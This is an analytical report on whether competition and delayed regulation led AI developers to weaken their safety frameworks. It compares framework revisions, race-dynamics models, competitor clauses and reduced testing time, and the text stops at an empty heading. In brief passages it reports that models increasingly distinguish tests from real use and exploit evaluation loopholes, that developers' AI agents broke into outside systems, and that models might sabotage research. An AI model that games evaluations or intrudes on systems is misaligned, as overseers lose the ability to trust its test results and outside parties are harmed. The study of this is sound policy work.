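Both companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare two versions of each. They listed seven changes, each of which lowered a score.

xAI's February 2025 text committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards. The August text says only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, and the later text says that it may do so. The company had labelled the February text a draft, so some readers will see this less as a broken promise than as one that xAI never finally made.

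xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The company published the new text without them the following month. The sequence invites suspicion, but xAI never explained the change, and it could have decided that the thresholds were badly set.

Stelling and colleagues noted that DeepMind had dropped the "2x" figure and made similar cuts to its thresholds for weapons and hacking. DeepMind had also promised that it "will" update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, but the new version says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company stopped listing the kinds of evidence it would use to monitor released models, and it replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also began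 to allow risk comparisons with competitors when deciding on releases.

Zhu examined the same two revisions and found that both companies had weakened more existing commitments than they had strengthened. DeepMind weakened 17, strengthened about seven and added eight, while xAI weakened 17, strengthened ten and added seven. The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues found that the notable changes lowered both companies' scores. It listed only changes that explained a loss of points, so its examples illustrate weakening but don't show how common it was.

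The studies aren't fully independent, because Zhu used some of the SaferAI examples to decide how to classify changes. Still, anyone can compare the old and new texts, and in many cases the later one is plainly less specific or less binding. The evidence of weakening is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, where losses outnumbered strengthened and added commitments combined. It is mixed for DeepMind, which in April 2026 strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

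Neither study shows why the companies made these changes. Zhu and the SaferAI researchers compared documents but did not test whether revisions followed a rival's release or whether companies under more commercial pressure made deeper cuts. METR lists a plan for periodic updates among the usual elements of a framework, so a revision alone is not a sign of pressure. DeepMind might have dropped its "2x" figure to give itself more freedom, or because it found the speed of AI research as hard to measure as Anthropic did, and the new wording is consistent with both explanations.

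## Should competition be expected to weaken safety before a law arrives?

Economic models of an AI race generally predict that competing developers will take less care than a single developer would. The models differ on whether each extra rival reduces care further, and at least one predicts that rivals will hold back if the danger is great enough. By contrast, research on industries that regulate themselves suggests that companies have a reason to promise more when they expect a law. In the chemical industry, though, promising more did not lead companies to pollute less.

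### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

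A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind losing when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The authors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, the width of the range of possible capabilities. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

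*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. A larger *µ* makes the race safer because winning then depends more on capability than on skimping on safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
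|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk in every column. The one exception, elsewhere in the model, is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

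The risk is also higher when teams know about their rivals' progress than when they know nothing about it. A leading team has a reason to cut its precautions if it knows a rival is close behind, though it can be careful if it knows it is far ahead.

The model explains why safety might be low, but the erosion hypothesis is that safety falls over time. For safety to fall, something has to change, such as the number of rivals or the size of the leader's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each lowering its precautions a little in response to the others. They describe this process in words but calculate only the equilibrium.

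### Do more rivals make it worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm has limited resources, so spending more on speed improves its chance of being first but leaves less for safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

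When more than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

The model assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that a catastrophe is possible. Its result on the number of firms also depends on total resources being fixed. This is reasonable for scarce chips and researchers over a few months, but less so over several years, when new companies attract new investment. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they can put more into safety as well as speed.

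Polborn (2025), one of the three, had earlier found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where two is the most dangerous number of players. In his model, every player brings out a product, and the least restricted product determines the chance of catastrophe. The benefit of loosening restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the contest when there are more players. Under Polborn's formula, two players are the worst case only if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain by winning.

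The number of frontier developers is therefore a poor test of the erosion hypothesis. Polborn makes a more useful prediction, which is that loosening spreads. A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival gains by relaxing them, because its own restraint no longer reduces the shared risk. Based on similar reasoning, some developers' policies contain a competitor clause that lets them relax a safeguard because of what rivals have done.

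### When rivals might hold back

Companies can also respond to each other's behavior. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can occur only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but the leader pauses until safety knowledge catches up if the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

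If developers behave like this, they should become more careful as their models become more dangerous. The slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 fit that prediction, although the accidents and political pressure of that year could also explain them.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to conflict with this, since it finds that information increases the danger, but its teams choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn later. AI developers make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point.

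Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common limit on the share of computing power the labs use for research, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan estimates that such a limit would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model doesn't show that a real race would be this fast or dangerous.

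Gan finds that if only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and the benefit is much smaller. In the Chicago model, rivals also slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment to safety. A developer that keeps a costly promise may therefore influence its competitors somewhat, but less than a law that binds them all.

### What a longer wait changes

A simple calculation shows how the wait for a law could matter. Suppose a firm can drop a safeguard now but will have to restore it when the law applies. It drops the safeguard if

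monthly gain × months until the rule > loss of reputation + cost of restoring the safeguard

In this example, which uses invented figures, a firm gains $2 million a month by dropping a safeguard. The gain comes from saving the computing power and time that safety work takes up, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the "alignment tax". The damage to the firm's reputation costs $15 million, and restoring the safeguard costs $5 million.

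| Months until the rule | Total gain | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $12 million | $20 million | Keep the safeguard |
| 27 | $54 million | $20 million | Drop it |

Dropping the safeguard breaks even at a wait of ten months. With a wait of 27 months, roughly the time between Anthropic's first policy and SB 53, a gain of about $740,000 a month makes dropping it worthwhile. The firm would need to gain more than $3.3 million a month if the wait were six months, which is roughly the notice developers had after Scott Wiener added the framework duty to that bill.

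Competition can increase a firm's monthly gain from weakening a safety measure, because a firm that keeps a slow safety test may lose customers to a rival that has dropped it. Competition between countries may also delay binding rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments sacrifice safety rules because they fear that other countries will overtake them. He considers this self-defeating, since AI capabilities spread too quickly for the extra speed to produce a lasting lead.

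The result depends on how long the damage to the firm's reputation lasts. The example treats the damage as a single loss, but customers might stay away for as long as the safeguard is missing. If that costs the firm $2 million a month or more, it has no reason to drop the safeguard, no matter how far off the law is.

The example also assumes that the law will require this safeguard. SB 53 lets developers choose most of their own thresholds, so a company that drops one may never have to restore it. In that case, the company keeps gaining after the law applies, and passing the law sooner would not have protected the threshold. The calculation therefore fits an audit with a fixed start date, as in Illinois, better than a promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

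### Why a coming law might raise safety

Companies can also try to make a law unnecessary, or at least milder, by improving their conduct before legislators act. This can work even if some companies do nothing, according to a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. In their model, a critical number of firms still cut their pollution to keep the industry's voluntary programme credible, because they would lose more than the others if it failed and stricter regulation followed.

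The largest AI developers are in a similar position, since SB 53's main duties fall on them. They can also shape a law by showing legislators a workable policy to copy. Their incentive to do this is strongest while a bill can still be amended, which is part of the period when the worked example predicts firms will drop safeguards.

Customers may also reward safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* a team gains nothing from a good reputation, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a model in which careless teams may be exposed and lose all their sales. Otherwise, teams divide the market in proportion to their speed. Leaving aside disasters and the cost of precautions, a careless team twice as fast as a careful rival earns less on average than that rival if its chance of exposure is above 25 percent.

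Insurers could add to this pressure by charging careless developers more, and courts could do so by making them pay for harm. Both work best for accidents common enough for insurers to price and small enough for a company to afford. They protect less well against the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, because a bankrupt developer cannot compensate everyone it has harmed.

### What happened in the chemical industry

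In October 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a voluntary programme meant to restore public trust. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The association made the programme compulsory for its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output.

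The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have but let them set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

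King and Lenox warned that an industry self-regulation programme can act as a "smoke screen". If every company adopts the same code, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst performers, which can then benefit from the programme's good name without doing what the code requires. AI safety frameworks have a similar design.

Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that, in a sample of 1,500 companies, members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. The study concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

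Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found weaknesses in that evidence. The slower improvement appeared in a calculation that did not correct for which companies had joined. Companies with harder pollution problems might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. A second calculation corrected for this but showed no statistically significant effect, perhaps because few plants had changed membership status and the data on output were poor.

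Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining, they predicted membership from pressures on a company's other plants. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might make a company more likely to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. Members' plants did not cut pollution per employee any more than comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the calculation, joining raised members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 7 to 9 percent.

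In the unadjusted figures, air pollution measured this way fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants during the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent elsewhere, which would have looked like a success. People could make a similar mistake with AI by crediting frameworks for precautions that careful developers would have taken anyway.

The results apply to the programme before it began requiring outside certification in 2002. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later praised its compulsory auditing. Both studies also measured routine pollution rather than major accidents, which are closer to the risks that AI frameworks address. The studies are still good evidence that companies can adopt a detailed code under public pressure without improving the outcome it is meant to improve.

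### How to tell the two predictions apart

Companies could weaken costly safeguards and add visible promises at the same time. Zhu found a mix of loosened and added commitments, which is consistent with both predictions, so the table lists more specific evidence.

| Evidence | If competition weakens safety | If companies want to prevent or shape a law |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature seriously considers a bill | Loosening continues while the law is still distant | Companies add or tighten commitments |
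| A rival drops a safeguard | Others follow | The largest companies keep theirs to protect the industry's credibility |
| Type of commitment | Those that delay a release go first | Those that legislators can easily see grow most |
| Companies that change most | Those under the most commercial pressure | Those with the most to lose from strict regulation |

The second column of predictions covers what companies promise, and Responsible Care shows why what they do should be checked separately. If a developer lengthened its safety framework without changing its testing or staffing, that would suggest it was managing its reputation.

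A company's support for regulation doesn't settle the question either. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may want common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals by sacrificing safety. A developer could therefore sincerely ask for a law while loosening its own policy. A bill's failure is also ambiguous evidence. The veto of SB 1047 lengthened the wait for a law and made the threat of one less immediate, so both theories predict less caution afterwards.

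## Did competition cause the changes that were made?

Competition helped cause the largest change, according to Anthropic. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development on its own, explaining that rivals might not pause too and that the federal government had done little about AI safety. The evidence that competition caused other revisions is weaker. OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival does without them, but it doesn't appear to have used that right.

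### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model needed level 3 safeguards that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the company's level 3 security was ready. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

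Version 3.0 has no such sequence. Anthropic instead separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as level 3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
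| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend level 3 safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on the threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | Argue strongly that the systems won't do this |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish the results | Make the argument for state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

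The two columns differ most in the last row. Version 2.2 required Anthropic itself to have security against theft by states before it could keep a model that dramatically sped up AI progress. That standard is now a recommendation. The company also dropped an earlier threshold, which covered models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. At that threshold, it had promised to argue in writing that it had made the risk from misaligned goals acceptable.

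Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as GovAI points out, did not lower any it already had. In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund also describe a change in the default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors had less. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

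In return, Anthropic added ways for outsiders to follow its decisions. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, and these also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks. Its roadmap lists safety goals that the company calls public but not binding. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must check any heavily redacted report on a model that reaches the AI research threshold.

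One addition deals directly with competition. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

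### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour would affect what Anthropic does. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the AI research threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

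In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay its own models until it can do so.

The third situation can arise at any level of capability. If a competitor introduces a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

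None of these commitments requires a delay in what is probably the most likely case, a race with at least one close rival whose safeguards are weak. The first two no longer apply if even one competitor is careless. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to establish. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

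The commitments still have some value, because a company that only wanted more freedom had no need to promise a delay if it was ahead of its competitors. They also became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic stated that it had met the AI research threshold. The amendments to that threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4 therefore affected both outside review and when the first two commitments could begin to apply.

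### The reasons Anthropic gave

In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The second reason was the lack of government action. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that discussions about safety "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to require the same safeguards. It listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among the structural problems with its old policy.

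These reasons depend on each other. A federal law requiring the same safeguards of every developer would have removed most of the disadvantage of keeping the promise. Anthropic could also have kept it without a law if it had no close rivals. This case is the most direct evidence that slow regulation and competition together led a developer to weaken a commitment.

The competition explanation has limits, though. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do. By some accounts it was even ahead of them. Zvi's critical essay on the change described its models as clearly at the frontier, and a leading company has more influence over the pace than one struggling to keep up.

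A company also has an interest in blaming rivals and the government for such a decision, because that sounds better than admitting that a pause would cost too much revenue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Duffy and Eadicicco wrote in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a CNN report from the same week, that he presented this as a judgement about safety, but they opened the report by saying that Anthropic had loosened the principle in response to competition. Both can be true, because a company that believes the world is safer with it at the frontier will see falling behind rivals as a safety problem.

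When version 3.0 took effect, SB 53 had already applied for 54 days and the European duties for more than six months. Neither law contains a common duty to halt, so version 3.0 fits the erosion hypothesis only if that duty is the missing rule.

### The case for the change and the case against it

Defenders of version 3.0 argue that the old promise had become harmful. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models had not reached it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely years in advance. He had already recommended a way out for developers with reckless rivals in the 2024 Carnegie piece.

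GovAI compares three choices that Anthropic had. The first was to keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. The second was to keep the promise but use its competitor clause to go ahead anyway, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the extra risk from its models. The third was to drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but came to prefer the third choice, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

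They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A developer that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

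Zvi accepts that announcing the change early was better than breaking the promise when it mattered. His main objection is that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

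Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so amending it didn't break its literal terms. But a promise to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when a pause becomes expensive, and staff seem to have encouraged people to believe the commitment was firmer than that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, conceded that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and he included himself in the criticism.

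The critics also question whether the political climate that Anthropic cited was outside its control. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Zvi quotes, argued that Amodei had helped to make a pause look unrealistic by dismissing the idea in his own essays. However, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as Duffy and Eadicicco report. GovAI's view is that Anthropic had taken some steps, but fewer than its own argument warranted.

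The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to argue for a voluntary approach when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, voluntary promises lengthened the wait for binding rules and then failed during that wait. Thomas replied that the commitments were meant to show legislators a working model they could turn into law. SB 53 partly supports him, because legislators copied the duty to have a framework, though not the promise to pause.

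### The change eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Opus 4 was the company's first model released with level 3 safeguards, so the revision narrowed a security standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

The standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Before version 2.2, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the people best placed to steal a model, though Anthropic still promised controls against employees without such access.

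Anthropic's explanation in its changelog rests on how it expected a disaster to happen. It thought the main danger at level 3 was that large numbers of people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model. In its view, these people were more likely to get around the model's refusals than to steal the weights, and only a few employees could steal them. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model itself.

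This is a reasonable argument about which threats matter most, but a less convincing reason to exclude the threat altogether, because one employee who leaked the weights could give everyone an unguarded model.

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic's next three flagship releases came 86 days apart on average. At that rate, a revision on a random date would fall in the eight days before a release about 9 percent of the time. The most natural explanation is that preparing for the release made Anthropic look closely at what its standard required. It may have found that it could not meet the old wording in time, or that the wording was careless and required work of little value.

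OpenAI had released o3 four weeks earlier, but that timing does not show that a competitor caused the change, because some rival has usually released a model within a few weeks of any date. Anthropic's security may not have got worse either, since the company may never have had the controls it excluded. To blame competition, one would need evidence that Anthropic set the release date because of a rival and then changed the standard to meet that date.

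### How competitor clauses work

Anthropic's competitor clause broadened in stages. The table also includes OpenAI's April 2025 clause, which OpenAI summarised when it published the second version of its framework.

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | AI must help with the defence, in the example given |
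| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Admit the overall risk; press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change in risk; announce the adjustment; find no meaningful increase in overall risk; keep safeguards "more protective" |
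| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | None needed, because most stronger safeguards are only recommendations | Go ahead without them | Explain the decision in a risk report |

Between the first row and the second, Anthropic changed competition from an emergency exception to an ordinary reason for lowering a safeguard. It made this change 16 days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The veto is unlikely to have caused the change, because the company had probably been drafting a revision of that size for much longer.

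OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second one in some ways. A release is easier to verify than a claim that a rival is about to pass a threshold, and OpenAI has to announce any adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The test of overall risk becomes easier to pass as rivals behave worse. If a rival releases a model that helps people make weapons, anyone who wants that help can already get it, so a second model with weak safeguards may add little danger. If several developers have clauses like this, each could move towards the least careful developer while staying slightly more careful. Polborn's model predicts that loosening spreads in this way. Fortune reported that critics of the clause when OpenAI published it included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

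Other developers use comparisons with rivals less openly. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind began allowing such comparisons in its release decisions in September 2025. Meta's March 2025 framework covered only models more capable than any existing one, so a rival's release could take a Meta model outside the framework without Meta deciding to relax its rules.

No developer appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not arisen, and it rewrote its policy instead of invoking the clause. OpenAI does not seem to have made the public announcement that its clause requires. So far, the clauses have mattered mainly because they show what companies expect from each other.

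### Other explanations for the changes

Anthropic's first explanation other than competition is that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. It reports that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

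This is a good reason to replace fixed thresholds with broader arguments about risk, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, because a developer can treat an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied level 3 safeguards without being sure they were necessary, and it found the burden reasonable.

Some future safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND ranks security for model weights from SL1 to SL5 and calls SL5 "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is roughly SL4. The old policy allowed that stronger security might be needed, so the SL5 example has some relevance, but it overstates the difficulty of the first step Anthropic had to take.

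Feasibility also depends on time. A company that can stop training for two years can build safeguards that a company forced to release a model every three months cannot. The old promise to pause was meant for cases where a model was ready before its safeguards. Calling the safeguards infeasible therefore partly means that waiting for them would harm the company too much, and much of that harm would come from competition.

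Political pressure is a third possible cause. In the week Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and effectively blacklist the company unless it rolled back some of its safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two events. Anthropic was refusing to give way on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and its scaling policy covered neither. According to Thomas, staff had also been able to read similar drafts for at least three months, and early discussions of the idea since January 2025. The ultimatum might have affected when the board approved the final text, but the policy can't have originated with it.

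The last explanation is legal exposure. Once SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, a court might enforce an unconditional promise to pause, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making one. Version 3.0 came less than two months after the law began to apply, which fits this explanation. The early discussions fit less well, because Wiener added the framework duty to SB 53 only in July 2025, although experts were already drafting the European code in January.

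Another way for Anthropic to limit its exposure was to keep its statutory duties in a separate compliance framework, as OpenAI has done since May 2026. A company that can separate its legal duties from its wider promises has less need to weaken those promises, if courts accept the separation.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

Several of these causes probably contributed to version 3.0, and a company's public statement cannot show how much each one mattered. Other evidence could.

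| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition without a common law | Internal documents that discuss rivals' releases or lost customers; Anthropic restores the pause once a law binds everyone |
| Thresholds that nobody could measure | Anthropic restores precise thresholds when better tests exist, whatever its rivals do |
| Safeguards that nobody could build | Security staff judged the standard impossible even with a long pause |
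| Political pressure | Drafts changed after contact with officials |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers asked for the change; developers soften mainly the promises that a court could enforce |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the only developers whose frameworks lost more than they gained, compete closely for business customers, which fits the idea that competition caused the changes. But they also had the oldest frameworks, and Anthropic's first policy was unusually specific, so they had more to loosen.

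GovAI feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By the end of June 2026, Meta and xAI had each loosened an important safeguard in their next revisions, while Google DeepMind's April update tightened more than it loosened. The timing doesn't show that Meta or xAI was following Anthropic, and xAI had already been loosening its framework in 2025.

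In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite is a useful test of competition's influence because the company was under heavy competitive pressure at the time. It was also applying tougher safeguards to training and improving its monitoring, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI attributed the changes partly to the Hugging Face breach and partly to its models' growing abilities. If the new framework turns out stricter than the old one, competition can't be the only factor that determines whether a revision strengthens or weakens safety measures, and a serious accident may matter more.

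## Has safety practice weakened, or only the text?

Safety practice got worse in some respects in 2025 and better in others in 2026. In 2025 OpenAI gave its safety testers less time, and Google and xAI released leading models before publishing safety reports on them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or held back some of their most capable models, and OpenAI twice stopped part of its training. Most of the most disruptive measures came after the companies' own AI agents broke into outside systems, so they are weak evidence that developers will accept delays when nothing has gone wrong.

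### How a promise and a practice come apart

A company can loosen a written commitment but keep the safeguard it described. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but by the end of November it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Practice can also weaken while the text stays the same, for instance if a company halves the time it spends on tests that its framework requires.

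OpenAI's written policy and its practice have not always changed together. In April 2025 it announced a framework with "stronger requirements" four days after a newspaper reported that the company had cut its testing. In the second half of 2026 it changed how it contains and monitors its models while the 2025 framework stayed in force. No one could have predicted either development from Zhu's count of weakened commitments.

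### Less time for testing at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its 2023 release, but by April 2025 they had days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester told the newspaper that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

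*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times based its story on eight people familiar with the testing. Other outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeated the story without adding sources, so all the coverage counts as one piece of evidence. It is still the most direct evidence that competition weakened safety practice, because it came from people close to the work who described a company hurrying to stay ahead of its rivals.

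The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline. OpenAI had no close rival when it tested that model, and it had little experience testing anything so capable. The company told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker. A thousand automated tests run overnight may also reveal more than a set of questions that took a month to write by hand.

But automation can't make up for all of the lost time. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A week of testing may therefore reveal less about a new model than it would have about GPT-4.

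When a journalist asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new framework. OpenAI had promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models, but its announcement gave no minimum testing time. A former employee said that safety procedures were kept so secret that even staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

Developers rarely disclose how long they test a model, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI later restored the testing time it had cut or whether its rivals made similar cuts.

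### Safety reports that came late

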